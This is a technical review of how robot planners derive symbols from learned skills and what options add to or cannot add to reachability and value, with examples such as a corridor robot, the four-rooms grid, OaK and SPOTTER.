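For example, a robot in a 10-metre corridor with a table at one end and a cupboard at the other might have two skills, "go to table" and "go to cupboard". Each skill stops somewhere within 30 cm of its target. Because both can start anywhere in the corridor, the robot's only useful symbols are "at the table" and "at the cupboard".

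| Goal | Can the two symbols express it? | Does it contain an effect set? |
|---|---|---|
| at the table | yes | yes |
| not at the table | yes | yes, that of "go to cupboard" |
| at neither end | yes | no |
| within 10 cm of the table | no | no |
| halfway, give or take 10 cm | no | no |

Even with "and", "or" and "not", the two symbols only divide the corridor into three parts: the two ends and everything between them. Any formula that is true at the halfway point, 5 metres, is also true at 3 metres, so no formula can describe the halfway point alone. The planner can state the goal "at neither end" but can't plan for it, because both skills finish at an end. Yet the robot passes the halfway point every time it crosses the corridor, and a command to stop its wheels there would achieve the goal of being halfway.

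The goal "within 10 cm of the table" fails for a different reason. The skill may well stop that close, but the robot can't count on it. Perhaps it always does when it starts from the cupboard. The image would show this, but the effect set doesn't, because it combines the results from all starting points. Konidaris and colleagues accept this loss of information when it doesn't affect which skills can run next. In one of their examples, a simulated hand stops slightly to the left or right of a button depending on where it came from, and can press the button either way.

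The theorem limits which goals are plannable, but not which goals someone can state. A user could describe the halfway point as a set of positions and supply a test for it. The corridor robot could then compare its two effect sets with that set and correctly report that it has no plan. The robot is unable to state the goal only if its learned symbols are its only way to express goals.

### Skills that change only some things

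Most robot skills leave much of the world alone. Closing a gripper doesn't move the robot, and driving across a room doesn't change what is in the cupboard. Konidaris and colleagues call such skills *abstract subgoal options*. Each has a *mask*, the list of variables that it sets, and leaves all other variables as they were. To compute its image, the robot drops whatever it knew about the masked variables, keeps the rest, and adds the option's effects:

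$$\mathrm{Im}(X, o) = \mathrm{Effect}(o) \cap \mathrm{Project}(X, \mathrm{mask}(o)).$$

Suppose the corridor robot also has the skills "open gripper" and "close gripper". The goal "at the table with the gripper closed" contains no skill's effect set, because "go to table" can end with the gripper open and "close gripper" can end anywhere in the corridor. But if the robot closes the gripper and then goes to the table, the image of that plan is exactly the goal. So the rule about effect sets no longer holds, and the test is whether the goal contains the image of the whole plan.

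The number of goals can grow quickly when skills control separate features. Ten subgoal options have at most ten different effect sets, but ten skills that control five separate features with two settings each can produce $2^5 = 32$ combinations, provided the skills can always run.

Konidaris and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated playroom, where a monkey cries out if a ball hits a bell while the lights are off and the music is on. The button for the music works only when the lights are on. No single skill produces darkness with music, but the agent can switch the lights on, start the music and switch the lights off again. The researchers worked out the symbols by hand from 33 continuous measurements and 20 skills, and an ordinary planner then solved the problem in a few milliseconds. In bad cases, however, the symbolic description can be exponentially larger than the set of skills,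 because some skills set several variables whose values depend on each other.

Combining skills doesn't help the robot reach the halfway point. In any state the robot can plan for, each feature has either a value that some skill gives it or its starting value. A robot switched on halfway along the corridor can plan to close its gripper there, but once it has driven to the table, it can't plan to go back.

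### Where the limit on stating goals applies

A designer's predicates can describe goals that the planner's actions cannot achieve, such as the book being on the floor. Symbols that come entirely from skills can also describe such goals, for example "at neither end".

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that starts with no predicates and learns them all by trying out its skills. The system was given 50 problems in a simulated kitchen, ten of them impossible. Averaged over five runs, it solved 74% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, and it correctly found no plan for any of the impossible ones. Its learned predicates could evidently represent goals its actions couldn't reach, well enough for it to search for plans. The perfect score on impossible problems is weak evidence of a good model, because a planner that never finds a plan would also score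 100%. A version that explored at random got the same score on them but solved only 4% of the easy problems.

The limit does apply when the planner can only get from a goal to a plan through its own symbols. The system in *STRIPS-WM* (2026) takes a picture of the desired situation, translates it into a list of learned predicates that are true or false, and searches for actions that produce the same list. The translation loses anything in the picture that the predicates don't cover. A picture of the corridor robot at 5 metres might become "at neither end", and if the robot had a skill that stopped at 3 metres, the planner would count that as success. This seems worse than reporting that there is no plan, because the user gets a different result from the one they asked for.

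The limit also applies when an agent chooses its own goals from a list of states that its skills define, even if its vocabulary could express other goals.

### Goals an agent may adopt

Theories of intention separately restrict which goals a rational agent may *adopt*. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) describe an agent's goals in terms of the possible worlds it has chosen. The agent can choose only worlds that are compatible with its beliefs, so it can't have a condition as a goal if it believes the condition will never come about. Rao and Georgeff (1991) set a stronger requirement in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). In their main version, an agent whose goal is to possibly bring something about must also believe that some course of events leads to it.

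Neither rule requires a plan. If the corridor robot can express "halfway", Cohen and Levesque's rule lets it adopt that goal as long as it doesn't believe the goal is impossible. Rao and Georgeff's rule requires the robot to believe the goal is possible, though a general belief, such as that its wheels can stop anywhere, could be enough. But if the robot assumes its list of operators is complete and believes possible only what they can produce, both rules forbid every goal for which an operator is missing. The robot then never searches for a way to reach such a goal, so no failed search gives it a reason to learn the missing operator.

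Goal reasoning also lets an agent switch goals while it acts. In a paper from the workshop collection *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues describe a simulated driver that hits a patch of ice during a turn. Without goal reasoning, the driver keeps trying to follow its route, turns the wheel further and crashes into a building. When it can reason about its goals, it detects that the car isn't responding as predicted, suspends the route goal and switches to avoiding a crash. It misses the turn but stops safely, plans a new route, and drives around the ice the next time.

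The goal of avoiding a crash was in the program from the start, so the driver didn't become able to state any new goals. But Bobrow and colleagues also give their agents *learning goals*, such as correcting an action's preconditions or finding a better way to describe a situation. If a search failed, an agent with such goals could set the original goal aside and look for the missing operator. Bobrow and colleagues offer a brief demonstration as evidence, and Aha and colleagues wrote in 2013 that goal reasoning had no mature application yet.

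### New skills bring new symbols

If skills determine the symbols, an agent that learns a new skill needs new symbols to plan with it. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes a cycle in which the agent learns some skills, works out the symbols for them, treats the result as a new and simpler planning problem, and learns further skills within that problem. The step from skills to symbols leaves no design choices, so the symbols the agent gets depend on which skills it learns. The corridor robot would get a symbol for the halfway point by learning to stop there.

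The loop can also make the vocabulary smaller. Konidaris describes a robot that moves an apple between two boxes and has separate skills for caging the apple in its gripper and for grasping it. Because the grasp always follows the caging, the robot merges the two. Later it combines everything into one skill that moves the apple to the other box. At that level it needs just two symbols, one for the apple being in each box. The gripper's position no longer matters for planning, so the robot can't state it at that level.

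This is safe as long as the agent keeps the lower levels. Konidaris shows why with a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, four of which are depots. The lowest level has 650 states, which record where the taxi and the passenger are. Skills for driving to the depots reduce these to 20 states, and skills for delivering the passenger to a depot reduce them to four. Given a goal, the planner starts at the top level and moves down until it reaches one where it can represent the goal and find a plan.

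| Goal | States at the level used | Planning time with the hierarchy | Planning time at the lowest level only |
|---|---|---|---|
| passenger at the red depot | 4 | under 1 ms | 1,423 ms |
| same, with the taxi at the yellow depot | 20 | 11 ms | 1,767 ms |
| passenger at a square that is not a depot | 650 | 1,343 ms | 1,315 ms |

The last goal is this domain's version of the halfway point, because every state at the upper two levels has the passenger at a depot. The planner can still reach the goal by going back to moving one square at a time, and the hierarchy adds only a little extra time. A real robot might have no such fallback, because planning directly in motor commands is often hopeless. Konidaris also designed the taxi's skills by hand, so the example demonstrates the symbols and the planning but not how skills are learned.

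An agent can also get new states from what it perceives, whether or not any skill is meant to reach them. Serafini and Traverso (2018), in *Learning abstract planning domains and mappings to real world perceptions*, describe a robot whose model has four rooms and no walls, in a building that has six rooms and two walls. The robot tries both of its planned routes to the goal and runs into a wall each time. Its model then contains no route, so it explores, for example by moving at random. When its position readings fit none of the rooms it knows, it adds a new one, and with two new rooms it can plan a way round the walls. The robot could state its goal from the beginning, but its vocabulary lacked the places on the way. The same method would give the corridor robot a state for the halfway point if something happened to stop it there.

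### Inventing predicates

Much of the recent work on growing a planner's vocabulary starts from recordings of successful behaviour. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) gave a block-stacking robot two predicates, one for a block being on another block and one for a block being on the table. These are enough to state every goal in the task but not to plan, because the robot can't represent whether its hand is empty or whether a block has anything on top of it. The system generates candidate predicates from a small grammar and uses 50 to 200 demonstrations to estimate which ones would make planning fastest. The predicates it kept correspond to holding a block, not holding it, having an empty hand, and a block having nothing on top.

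The goal vocabulary has grown in the sense that a user could now write "the robot is holding the red block" as a goal. But the system keeps a predicate because it helps reach goals the designer already had in mind, so there is no reason to keep a condition that plays no part in reaching them.

Later systems tie predicates to actions even more directly. In UniPred, by Wang and colleagues, the designer supplies the goal predicates, and a language model proposes whether each skill makes a possible new predicate true, makes it false, or leaves it unchanged. The system then trains a neural network to find a feature of the scene that changes in this way in the demonstrations. If the network can't find one, the language model receives that result and proposes another pattern. The training method comes from *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), where some of the learned predicates have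 no obvious name in English. For instance, a robot's action for dropping an object requires two predicates called P2_1 and P2_2, which its actions for looking and walking make true.

UniPred solved between 82% and 100% of new tasks in five simulated domains. On real robots, it scored 0.78 at clearing and wiping a table and 0.87 at retrieving objects from clutter, where 1 means success at the first attempt every time. A person choosing the next skill for the same robots scored 0.87 and 0.95. Without training to refine the language model's first suggestions, the success rate on new tasks in four of the simulated domains fell from 94% to 25%.

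This would not help the corridor robot, because neither of its skills ends halfway and no pattern of effects would pick out that point. Other systems use language models' general knowledge more freely, but still mainly to help with planning. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a model suggests predicates to add to an initial set, based on images from demonstrations. *ExoPredicator* (2025) gives the model the goal predicate and prompts it for a small set of the most essential others, while discouraging predicates that describe only an object's pose, which would include "halfway along the corridor".

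Yang and colleagues supply no goal predicates, so their system has to find those as well as the predicates it needs for planning. It asks a language model for a new predicate when either of two checks fails. The first check, on preconditions, fails when a skill worked in one state and not in another, but the current predicates predict success in both. The second, on effects, fails when the current predicates show the same change after a successful attempt as after a failed one. Most new predicates come from the first check, because an effect usually matters when another skill depends on it. But none of the robot's other skills depends on whether peanut butter is on the bread. Without the check on effects, the system would have no predicate for spread peanut butter, and spreading it could not be a goal. People often want a result for its own sake, so a vocabulary built from preconditions alone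 would leave out many ordinary goals.

*Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) combines predicate invention with skill learning, much as the skill-symbol loop does. A simulated robot tries to pick up a hammer and fails because the drawer it is in is closed. The robot uses reinforcement learning to find a movement that leads to a state where its old plan works again, and so learns to pull the drawer open. The planner still can't use the new skill, because no operator describes it. To get an operator, the robot needs a predicate for what pulling achieves, and its experience so far fits both "the drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer". The system therefore creates new situations in the simulator, including some with the drawer open near a different object, which favour the more general predicate, "the drawer is open". Training on the same amount of data without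 such situations lowered success rates by 10 to 36 percentage points in the first stage of training.

After training, the robot solved 70% of new tasks on average across four simulated domains, and could plan to open a drawer before running into trouble. A user could now also set "the drawer is open" as a goal. But the robot learns only from failures, and Li and colleagues choose the training tasks that cause them. The corridor robot would learn to stop halfway, and get a symbol for doing so, only if one of those tasks required it, for example if the robot had to stop there to move a box blocking the corridor.

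## What learned options add in theory, and what they cannot add

If the corridor robot learned to stop halfway, it would use wheel commands it already had. Every learned option likewise uses only actions the agent already had, and the proof is short given an exact definition. Most researchers use Sutton, Precup and Singh's definition from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999).

### Every option unfolds into primitive actions

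Besides its initiation set $I \subseteq S$, the states where it may start, an option has two parts:

- The *policy* $\pi(s, a)$ gives the probability of choosing primitive action $a$ in state $s$ while the option is running.
- The *stopping rule* $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in state $s$.

An option for opening doors, for example, can start in any state where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the handle, grasp it and turn it, and its stopping rule equals 1 once the door is open. A primitive action also counts as an option, with a policy that always chooses that action and a stopping rule that ends it after one step.

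A *policy over options* picks a new option each time the last one stops. At every time step, some option is running, and that option's policy chooses a primitive action. So any policy over options determines a policy over primitive actions, which Sutton and colleagues call a flat policy.

The flat policy may need memory, because the current state alone doesn't always determine the next action. For example, a robot holding a cup just above a table should lower its arm if it is putting the cup down and raise it if it is picking the cup up. Even with memory, the policy uses the same primitive actions.

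### What follows for reach and reward

Write $A$ for the primitive actions and $\Omega$ for a set of options. Let $R_A(s_0)$ be the set of states that the agent has some chance of entering from $s_0$ by choosing primitive actions. Define $R_\Omega(s_0)$ and $R_{A \cup \Omega}(s_0)$ in the same way, counting states that an option only passes through. Then

$$R_\Omega(s_0) \subseteq R_{A \cup \Omega}(s_0) = R_A(s_0).$$

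The set $R_A(s_0)$ is closed under the primitive actions, and every step of an option is a primitive action, so an agent that starts in $s_0$ never leaves the set. If the agent keeps its primitive actions, it can still reach every state in $R_A(s_0)$, and adding options doesn't change which states it can reach. If it replaces its primitive actions with options, it may no longer be able to reach some of those states, and it still can't reach any outside the set.

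The agent loses more than $R_\Omega(s_0)$ shows. The corridor robot's two skills take it through the halfway point, so that point is in $R_\Omega(s_0)$, but the robot can make a new choice only where a skill stops. A goal that has to hold at the end of a plan can therefore be achieved only in the smaller set of states where options can stop.

The proof assumes a fixed body and starting situation. A robot that learns to use a hammer lying in the room gains no new reachable states, because it could always have picked up the hammer using its motor commands. Bringing in a hammer from outside or fitting a longer arm changes $s_0$ or $A$.

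A new operator can still enlarge a *planner's* reachable set. If a ball blocks the door, the agent needs an option that clears the doorway, and the planner needs an accurate operator for that option. The planner can then make a plan that uses the door, which is how SPOTTER works. But accurate operators can't let the planner reach states that the primitive actions can't already reach.

The same reasoning applies to rewards. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total of discounted reward that the agent can collect from state $s$ with primitive actions, and let $V^*_\Omega(s)$ be the highest it can collect with options from $\Omega$ alone. Then

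$$V^*_\Omega(s) \le V^*_{A \cup \Omega}(s) = V^*(s).$$

Any policy over options can be rewritten as a policy over primitive actions, though its choices may depend on the past as well as the current state. In a Markov decision process, using the past can't raise the highest achievable expected return, because the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. So no policy over options can beat $V^*$, the optimal value with primitive actions, and an agent that keeps its primitive actions when it adds options can still follow the best policy made of them.

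Sutton and colleagues show how large the loss can be in an example where an agent crosses a plane in tiny steps. The agent has seven options, each of which heads straight for one landmark and can start only within a certain distance of it. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps, while the best route in primitive steps takes 425. If the agent interrupts an option whenever switching to another looks better, it cuts the corners and shortens the landmark route to 474 steps. They prove that such interruptions never make the expected total worse. The improvement is consistent with the inequality, because an option that stops early is a new option outside the original set.

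### Why a planner needs a model of each option

A planner has to predict what an option will do before the agent runs it. For an option $o$ that starts in state $s$ and runs for $k$ steps, the *option model* has two parts:

$$r(s, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k\right], \qquad p(s' \mid s, o) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(o \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps}).$$

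The first part is the expected reward along the way. The second combines where the option will stop with how long it will take, using the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If an option always reaches the door in exactly five steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $p = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so at the start of the option, being at the door is worth about 59% of its value on arrival.

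One standard planning method, *value iteration*, starts with a guess at the value $V$ of every state and repeatedly improves it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{o} \left[\, r(s, o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, o)\, V(s') \right].$$

In this formula, the planner gets all its information about an option from the option model. Without a model, it can't compute the bracket for that option, so it can never choose the option, however well the robot performs it. The agent could still learn by trial and error when to run the option, but it would have to run it many times in the world, and again for each new goal. The robot that had learned to pull a drawer open couldn't include pulling in a plan until it had an operator for it.

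An agent can learn an option's model by running the option to the end many times and averaging the results. Sutton and colleagues also give a faster method. After every step, it updates the models of all options that would have chosen the action the agent just took in that state, so the agent can learn where an option leads without ever running it.

A planner can also combine the models of shorter courses of action into the model of a longer one, as the method in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* (2012) does. This method can combine a model with itself, and repeating that step gives the result of running an option twice, then four times, then eight, without simulating each run.

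### Four rooms

The standard illustration is a grid of 104 cells that form four rooms, with four one-cell hallways joining neighbouring rooms. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. If a wall is in the way, the agent stays where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

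Sutton and colleagues added eight hallway options, two for each room. Each option can start anywhere in its room and takes the agent to one of the room's two hallways by a shortest path. They supplied accurate models of these options and ran value iteration, starting every cell except the goal at a value of zero.

In the first test, the goal was in a hallway. With the moves alone, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per iteration, so most cells still had a value of zero after two iterations. With the hallway options alone, the first iteration gave accurate values to every cell in the two rooms next to the goal, and the second reached all the other cells. By then the planner had an optimal policy. Each iteration also took less computation, because only two hallway options can start in a given cell and each has two likely outcomes, whereas there are four moves with four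 outcomes each.

Sutton and colleagues then put the goal in the middle of a room. Planning with hallway options alone could never solve this task, because according to their models the options stop only in hallways. An agent might still reach the goal by chance, since its moves are noisy and its path between two hallways may pass near the goal. When they let an agent learn by trial and error with only hallway options, the best it could do was run back and forth between hallways until it stumbled on the goal.

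Restoring the four moves solved the task. For the first two iterations, values spread from the goal one cell at a time. Once they reached a hallway, they spread from room to room through the options. By the fourth iteration, the planner had nearly correct values everywhere. With moves alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had a value above zero by then.

This example illustrates the inequality for values. The mid-room goal was achievable with or without the options. Adding the options to the moves made planning faster, but with the options alone, the planner couldn't find a plan that reached the goal.

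### Shorter searches, and why counting sequences misleads

Suppose a goal is 20 moves away and a planner tries every sequence of moves. With four choices at each step, there are $4^{20}$ sequences, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$. If the planner can instead choose among eight options at each point, and each option covers about five moves, four options in a row are enough. There are then only $8^4 = 4{,}096$ sequences, about 268 million times fewer.

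The comparison overstates the gain, mainly because many sequences of moves lead to the same cell. "Up, then left" and "left, then up" usually end in the same place, and a planner that stores each cell's value doesn't have to examine both. With single moves, value iteration takes 20 rounds over 104 cells with four moves each, or 8,320 evaluations. With two hallway options per cell, it takes two rounds, or 416 evaluations, so the options still help, but only by a factor of 20.

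The 4,096 sequences also include only plans made of whole options, and it is possible that none of them reaches the goal. If the planner keeps the four moves in case the options alone can't reach the goal, it has up to twelve choices at each step instead of eight. The count leaves out the work of learning the options and their models.

Adding options pays off in such a search only if they shorten the plan enough. With $b$ moves, $m$ added options and a shortest plan of $d$ moves that the options make $k$ times shorter, the planner has to try about $(b+m)^{d/k}$ sequences instead of $b^d$. This is an improvement when

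$$k > \frac{\ln(b+m)}{\ln b}.$$

With four moves and eight options, the search shrinks only if the options shorten the plan by a factor $k$ of more than about 1.8. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example well above this kind of threshold. With three options, an agent needs 30 steps, which gives $3^{30}$, or about $2 \times 10^{14}$, sequences. Adding a fourth option that combines the other three cuts the plan to ten steps and the search to $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences. But if the eight options don't shorten the 20-move plan at all, the planner faces $12^{20}$ sequences, about 3.5 billion times as many as with the four moves alone.

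A *macro*, a fixed sequence of actions, takes time whenever a planner evaluates it, including the many times when it doesn't help. Researchers who worked on macros called this the utility problem.

Options also change how an agent explores and what it can reuse. Random moves largely cancel out, so after 100 of them on an open grid an agent is typically only about ten cells from where it started. A single hallway option takes it across a room. Some reachable states require a hundred exact motor commands, a sequence that random trial would practically never produce, but an option can make reaching such a state likely. The agent also reused the same eight hallway options and models for both goal positions.

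Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of learning at several time scales, describe another benefit, easier credit assignment. An agent that made five long decisions can work out which one led to success more easily than an agent that made five hundred short ones. They also describe how a skill can get in the way. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn the movements, but it may fail at a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A robot working with motor commands could find that movement.

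### When options make learning slower

In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) tested these benefits on the same four rooms, with slightly less noisy moves. Their agents started in the upper left room, had a goal near the lower right corner, and learned by trial and error. One agent had four perfect options from the start, each leading to one of the hallways from anywhere in the grid. It took far longer to find the goal than an agent with no options.

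At first the agent has no information about where the goal is, so it chooses at random. The goal is at least five steps from any hallway, and any option the agent chooses takes it back to a hallway. With four moves and four options available, the chance of picking five moves in a row is 1 in 32, and those moves must also lead towards the goal.

The 1999 experiments had the opposite result. Agents with both moves and hallway options found even the mid-room goal much sooner than agents with moves alone, starting with the first attempt. The position of the goal probably explains most of the difference. The mid-room goal was only two cells from a hallway, where the options kept taking the agent. We can infer this distance because values spread one cell per iteration and took two iterations to get from the goal to a hallway.

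Jong and colleagues made the options useful either by withholding them for the first 20 attempts, until the agent had some idea of where the goal was, or by making them unavailable in the room with the goal. Both methods restrict the options, whereas programmers normally try to make a subroutine as general as possible.

Jong and colleagues also questioned earlier evidence that options help. Many programs that discovered options learned the options' policies by *experience replay*, which means storing past steps and learning from them again. The researchers gave one agent options learned this way after 20 attempts, and let another agent replay its stored experience without forming options. Both improved by the same amount. In some earlier experiments, the improvement attributed to options may therefore have come from replay alone.

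In another test, the agents started by assuming that every untried action was excellent, a common way to ensure thorough exploration. Options then did not change how fast the agents learned, even when one option led straight to the goal, because they still had to try every inferior action often enough to rule it out.

These experiments use one small grid and one family of learning algorithms, and they measure how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation a planner needs. But both papers cite 1998 work by Hauskrecht and colleagues, who found that adding options to the primitive actions can also slow planning by value iteration if the initial values are too high.

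One of the fastest learners in the 2008 experiments was an agent that used only options when outside the goal's room and only primitive actions when inside it. It never had to learn what each primitive action does in most of the other three rooms. Giving up primitive actions can therefore be worth the risk if the agent keeps them where it needs them.

### Replacing primitive actions without losing value

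In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) asked when an agent can replace all its primitive actions with options and still do nearly as well. They note that little was known about this because most earlier work added options while keeping the primitive actions, which never lowers the best performance the agent can achieve.

Abel and colleagues start from a function $\phi$ that groups states into larger abstract states. In the four rooms, $\phi$ might map each cell to its room. An option is *$\phi$-relative* if it can start anywhere in one abstract state and stops as soon as the agent leaves it. Once the grouping is fixed, one can choose only how each option behaves inside its group. They prove that each of four conditions is sufficient for such options to preserve near-optimal behaviour, and that another condition is necessary. They also extend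 the result to hierarchies with several levels of grouping.

The simplest way to preserve value is to give each room an option that already follows the best policy there, but such options are hard to obtain because finding them means solving the task. The hallway options come close to that policy in every room except one with the goal in the middle. Adding an option that walks to the goal cell would be enough for that room. So an agent can do without its full set of primitive actions, but to reach a goal it needs an option that ends there, and someone has to know the goal to provide one.

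*Realizable Abstractions* (2025) builds on this work. Its options also depend on which group the agent has just come from, so an agent can behave differently in a room depending on which door it entered through.

### How agents discover options

In the four rooms, people chose the hallways as places worth reaching. An agent that learns its own options has to find such places itself.

In *skill chaining*, which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009, the agent works backwards from the goal. It first learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby, and learns which states that option succeeds from. Those states become the target of a second option, and so on until the chain extends back to the start. Each option then ends where the next can begin, which is the condition for an arrow in the plan graph of Konidaris and colleagues. But the agent has to reach the goal at least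 once before it can learn the first option, so skill chaining doesn't help with a goal the agent never reaches.

Other methods look for states that are useful whatever the goal, picking out those that often occur in successful attempts, lead to unfamiliar states, or connect clusters of states, as hallways do. Jong and colleagues point out that their best agents benefited from not exploring three of the rooms thoroughly, but that an agent has to explore those rooms to discover that the hallways matter. They suggest that discovered options have to generalise to be worth the effort, for example by teaching the agent to walk straight through any empty room.

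Klissarov and colleagues similarly point out that discovering options takes computation and often extra experience, so an agent has to use the options long enough to save at least as much as it spent finding them. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test for measuring this kind of benefit. An agent first learns training tasks and derives options from its successful behaviour. The test then compares how fast agents with and without these options learn different tasks.

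### Options that help a planner

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) argues that methods for discovering options usually ignore how the planner will use them. It describes a cycle called STOMP (SubTask, Option, Model, Planning), in which the agent sets itself a subtask, learns an option that solves it, learns a model of the option, and plans with the model.

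By their definition, an option is useful to a planner if its model gives the highest value in the value-iteration formula for at least one state. It is more likely to do so if it collects plenty of reward on the way and stops in a valuable state. Their subtasks therefore keep the reward of the main task and add a bonus for stopping where some feature of the state is high. Suppose the agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, $\hat{v}(s) = \sum_j w_j x_j(s)$. The subtask for feature $i$ then values stopping in state $s$ at

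$$z^i(s) = \hat{v}(s) + (\bar{w}_i - w_i)\, x_i(s),$$

where $\bar{w}_i$ is one of the highest weights that feature $i$ ever has. The agent thus prepares an option for occasions when the feature matters more than it does now.

Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid with two rooms and one hallway. Between the start and the hallway lies a region where every step loses one point. A shortest-path option crosses this region, while an option that accounts for the reward goes around it. After learning the models from 50,000 random steps, the planner found a good policy much faster with the reward-aware option than with moves alone. It was slower with the shortest-path option than with moves alone, because it had to evaluate five choices in each cell instead of four, and the fifth was rarely part of a good route.

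The option took the detour when the bonus weight was 1, but at a weight of 100 the bonus for reaching the hallway outweighed all the penalties, and the option took the shortest path again.

In a larger test with four rooms, planning was fastest with options that took account of reward, followed by shortest-path options and then *eigenoptions*, which follow the large-scale layout of the environment and ignore reward. The slowest options were those from option-critic, a method that learns options directly from the main task without any subtasks. Planning with moves alone was slow at first but ended with slightly higher estimated values than planning with any set of options. The researchers warn that this difference may not be meaningful, because they were comparing the planner's own estimates. Still, the theory would lead us to expect it, since options don't improve the best possible result.

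The researchers chose the hallways as features by hand and ran the four steps one after another, so the experiment tests which options help a planner, but not how an agent would find the features. Such options also depend on the task. If the next task had no penalty region, the detour would only waste time.

Eigenoptions have since worked on a much larger scale. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built an agent called Wayfarer that discovers options from screen images while it plays. It learns features that change slowly. In the four rooms, such a feature might stay roughly constant within a room and change at the hallways. For each feature, the agent learns one option that increases it and one that decreases it. A timer on the screen also changes slowly, but it does so whatever the agent does, so Wayfarer trains its features to capture what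 the agent's actions affect.

Wayfarer adds the options to its primitive actions. On ten Atari games that are hard to explore or have long-delayed rewards, it outperformed all previous agents that learn from a single stream of experience. The largest gains were in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get through many rooms. The agent tended to use options at the edge of the territory it knew and to return to primitive actions as a region became familiar. Lintunen and Machado interpret this as the agent turning what it found with options into a policy over primitive actions. The options helped the agent find good behaviour that its primitive actions could always have produced.

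Wayfarer learns no option models, however, so a planner could not use its options to work out a route to a new goal.

### The OaK proposal

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, calls options a useful foundation for planning but argues that both the options and the abstractions that organise them should emerge through learning. It notes that early methods generally assumed much of this structure in advance.

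To meet this demand, Sutton proposes *OaK*, short for "options and knowledge". He described it in a 2025 talk that Amii, an Alberta research institute, published as *The OaK Architecture*. OaK adds a step for constructing features before the STOMP cycle and runs all the steps continually. The agent constructs a feature, poses the subtask of attaining it, learns an option for the subtask, learns a model of the option, and plans with the model. According to the abstract in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every weight also has its own learning rate, which the system learns.

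OaK reverses the order of Konidaris's skill-symbol loop, in which symbols follow skills. In OaK, the agent constructs a feature first and can make attaining it a subtask before it has any option that does so. If the corridor robot constructed a feature whose value was high near the halfway point, it could make stopping there a subtask and then learn how to do it. The agent's subgoals would still depend on which features it happened to construct, and its primitive actions would still limit which subgoals it could attain.

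Nobody has yet shown the whole cycle working on a large problem. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Richard Sutton said that he couldn't present large-scale examples because reliable continual learning was missing (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*). Neural networks that keep learning tend to forget what they learned earlier or lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on continual learning (BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

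In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that the field had no examples of an agent learning a model and then planning with it. This is too strong, since an agent did this on small grids in his own 2022 experiments. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered itself.

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes AgentOWL, a system that learns options and an abstract model at the same time and plans with them. It was tested in simplified Atari games and a simulated block-stacking task. By planning with options it had learned earlier, AgentOWL reached a goal that required a long and complicated sequence of primitive actions. But the researchers gave it an ordered list of goals and had it learn one option for each, so it did not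 have to work out which options were worth learning.

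## Simulation experiments in which a planner learns a missing action

AgentOWL had to learn one option for each goal on a list, whereas SPOTTER starts with a planner that has nearly all the operators it needs and has to discover the missing one. Sarathy and colleagues give SPOTTER no demonstrations, partial plan or information about what the missing operator should do.

Their test problem is the door blocked by a ball. The door is locked and connects two rooms, and the agent, the key and the ball are in the left one. The planner has operators for going to an object, picking it up, putting it down and using the key. A handwritten program carries out each operator.

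The planner finds no plan because `blocked(door)` is true at the start and no operator makes it false. The agent has to face the door to use the key, and it can go to the door only if `blocked(door)` is false. Picking up an object doesn't change this predicate. Putting an object down makes it *unknown* (a third value that SPOTTER's planner allows), because the object might land in front of a door. The agent can therefore pick up the ball and put it down, but the planner can't count on this to clear the doorway.

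### How SPOTTER finds the missing operator

When the planner's search fails, the agent explores with its primitive actions. At first it picks 90% of them at random, and this share gradually falls towards 5%. After each step, SPOTTER translates the grid into predicates and checks whether the planner can find a plan from the resulting state. No action earns a reward early on, so the agent wanders until it happens to move the ball out of the way. The planner then finds a plan made of operators it already had: go to the key, pick up the key, go to the door, use the key.

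The agent could now finish the task, but next time it would have to rely on luck again. SPOTTER therefore works backwards through the plan to find out what made it possible. If a condition $\sigma$ has to hold after operator $o$, then before $o$ the agent needs

$$\delta^{-1}(\sigma, o) = \mathrm{pre}(o) \cup (\sigma \setminus \mathrm{eff}(o)).$$

This formula removes what the operator brings about and adds what it requires. Applying it to each of the plan's four steps, starting from the goal that the door is open, gives four subgoals.

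| Steps still to come | What has to hold before them |
|---|---|
| use key | facing the door; holding the key; door locked |
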